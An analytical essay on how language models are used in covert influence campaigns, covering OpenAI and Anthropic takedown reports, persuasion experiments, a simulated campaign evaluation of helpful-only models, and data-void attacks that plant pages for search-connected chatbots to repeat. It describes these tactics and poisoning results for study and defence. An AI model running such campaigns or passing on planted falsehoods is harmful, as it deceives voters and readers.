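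### Seven posts from one request

Tweets generated by a single request to a language model can get very different numbers of views. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian content farm with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One user generated seven tweets with a single request, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed had over 150,000 views and the least-viewed had 57.

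The first account had over 600,000 followers and the second had 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than machine authorship. This is almost certainly right about the gap between the two tweets, since the same model wrote both for the same user at the same moment. Followers may not explain the whole gap, because the larger account had about 725 times as many followers but over 2,600 times as many views. X may have promoted the more successful tweet, or that tweet may have been better.

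However, the comparison includes no tweets by people, so it can't show whether machine-written text does better or worse than human writing from the same account. It also covers only six tweets. It does show that a campaign can have all the text it wants and still reach only 57 people. Generating text doesn't give an account followers. A campaign that wants an account with 600,000 followers must build one over years, or buy, borrow or steal one.

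Rybar's own plans are further evidence of this. The user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients, which included running social media accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and providing a network of accounts to amplify messages. Other plans involved local agents and large events in African countries, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. At Musser's figure of 44 cents per post, that would pay for well over a million posts written by people, so most of the money was clearly meant for something else.

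### How much a reader's mind changes

Cheap text could still matter a lot if it persuaded people better than human propaganda does. The best direct comparison used GPT-3, which is now very old. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write articles arguing for the same claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico. The researchers then surveyed 8,221 Americans.

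| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |

GPT-3 therefore achieved 19 of the 23 percentage points that the human propagandists achieved. Nobody had removed its weak articles, and Musser notes that 2 of the 18 missed the point they were supposed to make. When a person fluent in English improved the instructions or discarded the weak articles, GPT-3 could match the originals. Later models presumably write better propaganda, but the result mostly supports the view that models save money, since readers believe the machine's version about as often as the human one.

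Agreement nearly doubled after one article partly because the subjects were obscure. Few Americans have a settled view on who promised to pay for what in a deal they have never heard of. An article about abortion or a presidential candidate would have to overcome opinions that readers already hold.

Conversation is different because propagandists have never been able to afford a skilled writer to argue with every voter individually. Narayanan and Kapoor thought personalised conversation, not cheaper messages, was probably the biggest threat from language models. Two large studies from 2025 tested something close to this.

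In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues, 707 in total, with one of 19 models. A conversation changed opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a 200-word message from the same model. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. Between a third and a half of the effect remained a month later.

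Adapting the argument to the individual added little to its persuasive effect, much less than many people had feared. This counts against one part of the forecast by Goldstein and colleagues, who had expected tailored messages to be an important advantage, although they said the benefit was uncertain. Using a larger model also added little. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence.

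The models' claims were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that whatever made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to make facts up made its claims less accurate but not significantly more persuasive, which suggests that falsehoods don't persuade better than the truth. The models seem to have persuaded people by producing many specific claims quickly, and to have made false ones when they ran short of true ones.

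If fabrication adds nothing to the persuasive effect, a propagandist loses little by asking a model for a lot of evidence without telling it to lie. The model will supply some falsehoods anyway, and a developer looking for requests to lie won't find one.

The other study, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), concerned real elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. These effects are small but larger than those usually measured for television advertisements. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the effects among opposition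 voters were around 10 points. The American effects may have been smaller because most people already knew the candidates so well.

Here too, the models mainly used facts and evidence, and they were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from doing so. In all three countries, the models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the other candidate, though nobody had told either group to lie.

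### Paid participants and passing readers

Researchers recruited all of these participants, put the text in front of them and usually paid them to focus on it. The British participants talked to the model for about nine minutes on average. Someone scrolling through X may look at a post for one second, and X counts that as a view.

Suppose that 2% of the people who see a link read the whole article, and that it affects them as much as GPT-3's articles affected the participants, so that 19 in 100 come to agree who otherwise wouldn't have. A thousand views would produce 20 readers and about four converts. The Rybar tweet with 150,000 views would produce about 570 converts, and the one with 57 views would most likely produce none. The 2% is a guess, but any realistic value makes the effect per view a small fraction of the effect in the experiment.

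People also choose what to read. Those who already believe in American war crimes are more likely to open an article about them, and it can't convert them because they already agree. Friends, newspapers and rival campaigns will contradict some of what other readers see. Repetition, however, might increase a real campaign's effect, since a campaign can show people the same claim dozens of times, while most experiments show it once.

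Conversations lose even more of their effect outside the laboratory, because the target has to keep replying to a stranger. But people who do reply are choosing to pay attention, and after weeks of conversation they may come to trust the account in a way that a nine-minute experiment could not measure. The experiments might therefore overstate the average effect on the public and understate the effect on a few people. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question.

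### Software that runs the whole campaign

The example with 10 units became interesting only when software ran the accounts as well as writing the posts. Developers now test whether a model can do both by giving it control of a simulated campaign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes one such test. The model works as an agent, taking one action after another without waiting for instructions. It has to run a weeks-long campaign on several imitation social media platforms, where it can obtain accounts, publish posts and check how they perform. The simulation also bans accounts and limits how often they can post, so the model has to adapt.

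There are two assignments. In one, the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting by creating a fake grassroots movement. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups in a country and tries to inflame them. Anthropic used "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests, because it wanted to measure ability and not willingness. Each model attempted each assignment eight times at every one of three difficulty levels. These are the median scores at the hardest level, out of 32:

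| Model (helpful-only version) | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored about 90% on both, which is in the range Anthropic associates with the higher of its two thresholds for this kind of danger. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work of a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated groups. It reaches the higher one if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships with people, exploit their trust and lastingly change their beliefs without their noticing.

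Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The model had scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one well above it. Also, Claude simulated the people the model was trying to influence, so nobody knows whether real people would have trusted it or changed their minds.

The second reason is a good one, because a model may be unusually good at convincing a copy of itself, and simulated users read every message they receive, which makes them even more attentive than paid participants. This weakens the evidence that the model can persuade people, but does little to weaken the evidence that it can do the campaign's routine work. Most of the work of distribution is routine, such as opening accounts, keeping to a schedule and replacing banned accounts, and it requires persistence more than persuasiveness. The main doubt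 about the model's ability to do this work is whether the simulated platforms resist as hard as real ones, which employ people to find such accounts and change their methods when a campaign adapts.

Models have improved quickly at running influence campaigns. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of an earlier version of the test, reports that in April 2026 the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview met 59.5% of 70 criteria for discouraging voters and 42.1% for inflaming divisions. Anthropic and outside evaluators judged that it still needed substantial human direction for most steps and couldn't manage networks of fake people effectively alone. The newer version of the test uses a different scale, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. On the newer version, Mythos 5.1 scored at least five points out of 32 higher than Mythos 5 on each assignment.

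The public can't use the helpful-only versions, and the fully trained ones refused both assignments. A propagandist would need a model of similar ability that doesn't refuse.

Criminals have already automated part of this work for a different purpose. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating agency and passed its targets on to a mix of software and human staff. Judging by what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, they may have been dealing with hundreds of men at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The scammers largely automated the conversations, but the men found the chatbot through paid advertisements.

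## What documented campaigns have achieved

Real campaigns are better evidence than experiments and simulated platforms, which can only suggest how a campaign would do outside a study. OpenAI alone exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Most such operations reach almost nobody. Two that OpenAI exposed that October did much better, mainly by deceiving editors, schools and their own employees.

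### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 through the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Nimmo is now principal investigator at OpenAI, according to CyberScoop, so he helps apply the scale he designed. The scale measures how far a message spreads beyond the accounts that launched it. A breakout happens when people unconnected with the campaign pick up the message. The last column of this table uses an invented rumour that a town's hospital will close as an example.

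| Step | How far the message gets | The hospital rumour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | Forty fake accounts post it on X and reply only to one another |
| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or breakout on one platform | The accounts also post it on Facebook and Telegram, where nobody else shares it |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout to real audiences | Residents share it in their own Facebook and Telegram groups |
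| 4 | Media outlets outside social media | The local newspaper reports it as fact |
| 5 | Prominent people | A member of parliament condemns the closure |
| 6 | A change of policy or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Residents blockade the hospital |

An article with only fifty readers can reach step 4 if a real outlet publishes it. If nobody passes on a video, it can stay at step 1 even with a million views. The scale is still practical because it relies on evidence an investigator can find, such as a newspaper article, rather than on a count of the people who believed it, which an investigator can't get.

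### OpenAI's ratings up to August 2026

Few of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks rise above a 1 or a 2, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. These are some of its ratings:

| OpenAI's report | Operation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | None above 2 |
| October 2024 | Stop News | 3 |
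| October 2025 | A Chinese network posting comments | 2 |
| June 2026 | Two Chinese campaigns, on tariffs and data centres | 1 and 2 |
| August 2026 | A fake institute run from Russia | Low end of 3 |
| October 2026 | Fake journalists run from Iran | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| October 2026 | A front organisation run from Russia | 5 |

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes how the first five groups worked. They used models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for accounts, translate text and fix code. This gave them more text with fewer language errors, but OpenAI found no meaningful increase in their audiences. All five mixed machine-written text with older types of material, such as memes copied from elsewhere. Some generated replies to their own posts to create the appearance of interest, and some published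 the model's refusal messages by mistake. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increased output and improved translation but didn't solve the main problem of getting the material in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

Stop News's rating of 3 shows that an operation can get a middling rating without attracting much of an audience. OpenAI based the rating largely on what looked like partnerships with other organisations. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI stop news 2025* (2025) reported that the operation's main X account had 172 followers and that none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them.

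The Chinese network in the table posted comments on several platforms. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI nine emdash line*, often only the network's own accounts replied to its posts or reposted them.

The two campaigns from June 2026 also stayed small. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls one of them "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans angry that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to produce comments and images, which fake accounts posted on X alongside links to genuine news stories. The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked US trade and technology policy. OpenAI rated it 1. CyberScoop reports that the two campaigns were rated 1 and 2, so the data-centre campaign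 presumably got the 2.

Neither campaign is a good example of people instructing a model to lie. Whether data centres raise household bills is a real political question, and the operators repeated a complaint many Americans already had. The plainest falsehood OpenAI reported was that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, but the X accounts that spread it don't seem to have used OpenAI's models to write it. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI isn't neutral, because it has sought money to build data centres. But OpenAI also reported that the foreign campaign against data centres failed, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted to discredit their critics.

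### The institute that copied its articles

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed a more elaborate operation. The International Burke Institute described itself as an expert community in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favorably.

ChatGPT wrote posts and replies that promoted the website, but OpenAI's models wrote none of the articles on it. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration named an Australian professor of food science as its author. Some of the other text looked like machine translation from a Slavic language. A report on Germany called the country's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light.

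This goes against part of the forecast by Goldstein and colleagues, who expected that propagandists with language models would no longer need to copy and paste. The people behind the institute had a model and copied articles anyway, probably because they wanted the authority of real scholarship. A model can imitate a scholarly article, but the imitation won't have been published by Cambridge University Press, as one of the stolen articles was.

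Typical posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of step 3. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also calls the reach modest. It adds that the institute has angrily disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings but has not addressed UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

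### The Russian front in Latin America

OpenAI gave its first rating of 5 to an operation it named Dark Clark, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The operation worked from Russia to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

The operators of a Russian influence operation controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They used an invented persona, Mia Clark, to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The evidence suggests that the researchers did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, counts more than 60 articles published through the centre.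 OpenAI concluded that the researchers had produced most of its content as original research.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly for office work, chiefly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the workload. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these fakes included supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

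The 5 came from a hoax in Peru. The operators say that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from an address that seemed to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering the country.

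It is hard to credit a language model with this result. Even if ChatGPT wrote the email, a letter telling a school to hold an event needs only a few sentences, and the operators could have written it themselves or paid someone to translate it. The main lie was the sender's identity. The event took place, so no fact-checker could have stopped the story by showing that it hadn't happened. The case also doesn't fit the scale neatly, because the school took concrete action, which belongs to step 6, before any newspaper had heard of the event.

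The fake recordings are closer to what people fear. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In March, fact-checkers there also addressed a TikTok video that falsely accused the government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

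If ChatGPT wrote the script about the water supply, then a government responded to a falsehood written by a language model. But the script would have been no longer than a social media post, and Musser estimates that a person can write one for about 44 cents. An actor could have done the voice, since few people in La Paz would have known how the employee was supposed to sound. The timing was probably more important than the script or the voice, because people in a political crisis have some reason to believe that a government might cut off their water.

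A denial also does not show how many people believed the rumour. Johnson suggests that officials tend to deny a story once it has grown too big to ignore. But a government facing protests might deny a rumour about water very early because it fears a panic.

The operators' own claims about their results are unreliable. OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The Peruvian hoax can at least be checked against press reports, though there is less evidence of how many schools fell for it.

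### The Iranian journalists

The Iranian operation in the same report relied more on the model's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and, under their names, offered online publications long English-language articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or syndicated under the seven names in about a dozen outlets.

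Most of these outlets were small or medium-sized and covered international affairs. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in the UK-based Middle East Monitor. At Daily Kos, a progressive US news site, the article appeared in a community section where anyone can post without staff review. The total of almost 100 therefore includes both articles that editors chose to publish and posts that didn't need an editor's approval.

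Antoniuk reports that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, yet the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Most people who read an article never respond to it, so people may still have read these, but nobody has good evidence of a large readership. The rating of 4 doesn't depend on there being one.

AI gave the operators the convincing English they lacked. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped them write text that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled a lot more with this a few years earlier. Goldstein and colleagues had forecast this benefit. AI's ability to produce text in volume can't explain the result, because one full-time writer could have produced as many articles. They appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 at a rate of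 between six and seven a month, or about one a month for each invented journalist.

But help with English is different from writing falsehoods on request. The author's name was the only thing certainly false about every article. A model could refuse every request to state something untrue and still improve the grammar of an opinion piece about the war, because it has no way to detect that the author doesn't exist. Methods for catching lies that a model was instructed to tell would also have missed most of this.

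The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, the kind of mass-produced text that many people expected. They could post these comments at will, but OpenAI found few likes, views or replies and rated the comments 2. The operators' articles, which used the same model on similar subjects but had to get past editors, scored 4. The scale exaggerates the difference somewhat, because publication in a real outlet counts as step 4 however few people read it. Still, the difference is consistent with the evidence from the Rybar tweets, where a text's audience depended mostly on the account that posted it.

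According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also found that, across its 30 cases, operations that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Propagandists were doing this long before they had language models. NPR notes that a Russian operation linked to the Internet Research Agency posed as an independent news outlet in 2020, and OpenAI compared the Social Research Center to that operation. OpenAI judged that both of the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

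### More text, few readers

A year before these two cases, the analysis company Graphika reviewed nine campaigns that used AI. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) compared these campaigns with the forecast by Goldstein and colleagues and with similar warnings from the time. They concluded that expectations of more sophisticated and convincing campaigns had been largely overstated. Operators were producing more material, and faster, but the quality was low and, judging by public engagement figures, few real people took an interest.

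The documented examples are often comic. CopyCop, a Russian network, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes published articles that still contained the instructions to the model. A network that Graphika calls Falsos Amigos, very likely based in China, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to pass off articles by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as independent journalism, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures. A separate pro-Russian campaign released a film with an imitation of Tom Cruise to attack the International Olympic Committee.

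Two of the cases don't fit the conclusion so well. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels praising China, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy count it among the failures because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. They don't show that the views were fake too, though that is possible, and people do watch videos without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also describe engagement with CopyCop's posts as minimal, but they cite a French government agency, VIGINUM, which found that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Those judgements are hard to reconcile unless VIGINUM counted attention that doesn't show up as likes and comments.

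The 2026 cases support the review's finding about volume, since the comments about data centres, the posts for the fake institute and the Iranian comments all reached few people. But its finding about quality is out of date for the better operators. Editors published the Iranian articles for over a year, apparently without noticing anything wrong with them. Many operators are still careless. A Telegram channel connected with the fake institute posed as an American news outlet and promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Its operators had used ChatGPT to make the channel's profile picture, and it could presumably have written better English for them too.

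The Social Research Center improved the quality of its output by paying people to do real research. That is slow and expensive, and language models were supposed to reduce both the time and the money a campaign needs.

### Measuring what the model added

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations. State propaganda institutions were among the users it caught. The report uses the term uplift for how much more harm an operator caused with AI than without it, and looks at uplift in speed, scale and depth. Bezhan reports in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* that Anthropic stopped Iran's attempts to use its models for state propaganda and for spying on ethnic minorities and dissidents.

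Anthropic sets out its three measures in the part of the report about hacking, where they work well because a thief who can break into twice as many companies in half the time will usually do more damage. With propaganda, speed and scale describe how much an operator publishes, not how many people read it. The operators of the data-centre campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and for help editing their work reports. This probably saved them many hours, but it made little visible difference to the public because hardly anyone outside the campaign engaged with the posts.

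An influence operation can therefore have a high uplift and a low Breakout rating. Dark Clark seems to have been the opposite, with a rating of 5 and little uplift. Using the model may have hurt the operation more than it helped. Linvill told NPR that the operators, like many other people, were using AI to do less work, and that this helped get them caught. They wrote their internal reports in ChatGPT, which left a record of their plans, staff and supposed successes on an American company's servers.

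The model probably improved the quality of the Iranian articles, but how much it helped depends on what the operators would have done without it. OpenAI thinks the operation resembled a commercial firm running campaigns for hire, and such a firm could have paid a fluent editor to polish seven articles a month. Using the model was cheaper and meant that one fewer person had to know about the campaign.

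### Elections

The strongest warnings were about elections, and companies reviewed their own warnings after the many elections of 2024. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that Meta found in December 2024 that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way". Anthropic said the same month that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of all use of its models, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote.

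Meta's conclusion is more useful than Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's figure is a share of all use, so it would stay tiny even if a large campaign were running, and it also counts harmless questions, such as students asking how the Electoral College works. The number of refusals is hard to interpret too. ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US politicians in the month before the election, but nobody knows how many of those users wanted to deceive voters rather than amuse their friends.

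Both companies took about a month after the US vote to publish these assessments, so it is early to expect anything as complete about the November 2026 midterms. The campaigns caught in the months before the midterms are not enough to establish what happened in the final weeks. Investigators might not find a campaign that began in late October until well into 2027. The Iranian journalists, for example, had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI exposed them.

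### Campaigns that investigators miss

A company can see how people use its own models but not how they use others. OpenAI could establish that its models hadn't written the fake institute's articles, but it couldn't search a competitor's logs. Operators do move between products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links the people OpenAI had caught the year before to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. Lautman cites an investigation that found invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude at Politology, a Russian network that Dark Clark may have been connected to. So when OpenAI reports that a model did little of the work, it can be sure only about its own models. OpenAI's June report notes that China's strategy for such operations favours locally run models, which no company can monitor.

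The campaigns that investigators catch may also be unusually clumsy. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns are skilful and 80 are careless. If investigators catch 10% of the skilful ones and 50% of the careless ones, they will expose 2 skilful campaigns and 40 careless ones. Skilful campaigns would then make up about 5% of known cases but 20% of all campaigns. These numbers are invented, but some bias of this kind is very likely because investigators look for spelling mistakes, repeated posts and leftover instructions to a model.

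Publication creates a bias in the other direction. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and it warns that they aren't typical misuse. Other companies have similar reasons to write about elaborate operations and leave out dull ones. Readers therefore can't work out from published reports what share of campaigns succeed.

The rise in ratings from 2 to 5 is hard to read as a trend. Stop News already had a 3 in 2024, the campaigns of June 2026 were back at 1 and 2, and both of the high ratings appeared in a single report. OpenAI also had an unusual advantage with Dark Clark, because the operators described their own hoaxes in detail and investigators could then look for press coverage. Without those descriptions, an odd school event in Lima and an angry politician in Poland might never have been linked to a Russian operation. Earlier campaigns may have had similar successes that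 no one traced back to them.

Even a complete list of campaigns and their audiences wouldn't show what people came to believe. In the experiment with propaganda written by GPT-3, researchers could compare people who had read an article with people who hadn't. The published accounts of the Bolivian recording and the Iranian articles include no such comparison. The Polish politician's proposal illustrates the difficulty. It was a public reaction to a Russian hoax, which is why the operation scored a 5, but the politician, who is on the far right and detests Bandera, may have held the same opinion for years.

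## How false text reaches people through other AI systems

Few people see posts from an account without followers, but a false web page can still reach people through a chatbot that finds it in a web search. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented food supplement called Ulvexa. Someone publishes a few pages praising Ulvexa and recommends it in a forum for parents. A parent then asks a chatbot whether it is safe for children. The model learned nothing about Ulvexa in training, so it searches the web, finds the planted pages and writes a confident answer based on them.

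On an ordinary search results page, the parent would have seen a short, odd list of websites and might have become suspicious. The chatbot's answer doesn't show this list. The chatbot may not even have opened the websites. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search-connected models often answer from the short extracts in search results without opening any pages.

Refusal training and lie detectors don't help here, because the parent's question is innocent and the model isn't lying.

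This route weakens the argument that distribution holds propagandists back. A web page doesn't need followers to reach people. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) puts Google's traffic alone at 16 billion searches a day, and search companies are moving from lists of links to written answers. But users still have to ask a question that leads the chatbot to the false text. Guerra and colleagues assume that something, such as the forum post, has already made the user curious, and somebody had to put that post where parents would read it. The post only has to prompt those parents to ask, though, because the chatbot's answer may then convince them.

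### Data voids

A planted page about Ulvexa would have no competition because Ulvexa is a *data void*, a topic with so little reliable coverage that planted pages dominate search results. A planted page about who won the Second World War would have to compete with millions of accurate ones. News creates data voids because people start searching before reporters have published anything. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before any official information. A void can also form around an obscure village, a newly invented term or an old term that journalists no longer use.

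Guerra and colleagues set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers, including some that warned the user and a few that only listed the page as a link. Asking in a sceptical tone reduced that share only slightly. Answers that used the planted material included a warning 26.8% of the time, so about 22% of all answers passed the material on without a warning.

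The rate rose to 42.3% when the researchers excluded pages on new sites that search engines had to find on their own. Established sites are scarcer and more expensive, so an attacker still has to pay something for distribution.

One page was often enough, and a person can easily write that, so a language model adds little to an attack on a single void. It could help someone fill thousands of voids, but journalists often ignore a question because few people ask it. If 1,000 planted pages each covered a question that 50 people ask, and 22% of the answers passed on the falsehood without a warning, about 11,000 people would receive a falsehood. By comparison, one of the Rybar tweets had over 150,000 views, although people probably pay more attention to an answer they asked for than to a post they scroll past.

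### Experiments from 2021 and 2023

Researchers studied planted falsehoods before chatbots could search the web. The systems they tested are long obsolete. Each consisted of a retriever, which picked a few passages from a fixed collection, and a reader, which worked out an answer from those passages.

Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, started with a million Wikipedia paragraphs. They paid people to write false versions of about 2,000 of them and had a model produce many more by replacing names, dates and phrases. They added the false paragraphs to the collection and counted how often a question-answering system still gave exactly the right answer. The table shows the results for the most accurate of five reader models.

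| False passages added | Share of the collection | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.3% |
| Written by people | 0.2% | 58.2% |
| Written by people and a model, without knowing the questions | 4.0% | 48.1% |
| Written by a model to change the answers to the test questions | 1.0% | 29.5% |

The five readers' average losses ranged from about 8% to 53% of their original accuracy. A better retriever found more of the right passages in the clean collection, but it also lost more accuracy once false passages were added, perhaps because they were on exactly the right topic.

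People struggled with false text too. In a test by Pan and colleagues, readers answered 87% of questions correctly when given a real passage and three unrelated ones, but 69% when the other three were false versions of the real passage. The best reader scored 75% with the false versions.

In 2023, *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* used GPT-3.5 to write false documents and tested how they affected question-answering systems. The researchers added one document for each of about 3,000 questions, so false passages made up about 0.1% of the collection or less. The systems lost between 14% and 87% of their accuracy, depending on the system and the kind of document. The most damaging documents were written to mislead software, and people would have spotted them more easily than the others. Losses were often larger for questions about COVID-19 news than for general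 knowledge, which the paper attributes to the news collection containing less evidence.

The researchers also tried some defences. A detector of machine-written text worked well (an AUC of at least 0.91) when they trained it on documents from the same experiment, but little better than guessing (0.51 to 0.65) when they trained it on other machine-written text. Warning the reader that some passages might be misleading improved its answers with some kinds of document and made them worse with others. The most successful defence was to split the passages into groups, get an answer from each group and take the most common one. This recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy, but required running the reader several times for every question.

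These losses are weak evidence about current chatbots, because the older models had learned to answer from passages that were always reliable. Newer models can weigh one source against another, and some do it very well. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted pages in the search results of 13 recent models and asked the models for advice on health, money, law and computers. On average, the models recommended what the pages promoted in 13.4% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 31.4% of the time. The pages promoted products and services rather than political claims, and the researchers guaranteed that the pages would appear in the results, whereas a real attacker would have to get them there.

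### How often chatbots repeat Russian claims

The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit, reported a much higher figure in its October brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The researchers looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. They turned these into questions for two models with web search, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

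But the brief counts very different answers as repeating a claim. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral answered yes. Claude answered that the Russian defence ministry said so, and added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Both count towards the 70% or so, although Claude's answer is close to what a careful journalist would have written. The brief's other figures make it possible to separate these answers:

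| Share of all 128 answers | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it but questioned or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it and named the source, without comment | 8% | 23% |
| Stated it as true | 20% | 34% |

The difference between the models is consistent with the results of a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language, which tested 60 models on Russian propaganda. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third.

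The brief covers only two models and uses questions chosen because chatbots were likely to fail on them, so its rates don't apply to ordinary questions. The answers also varied a lot. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to presenting it as settled fact.

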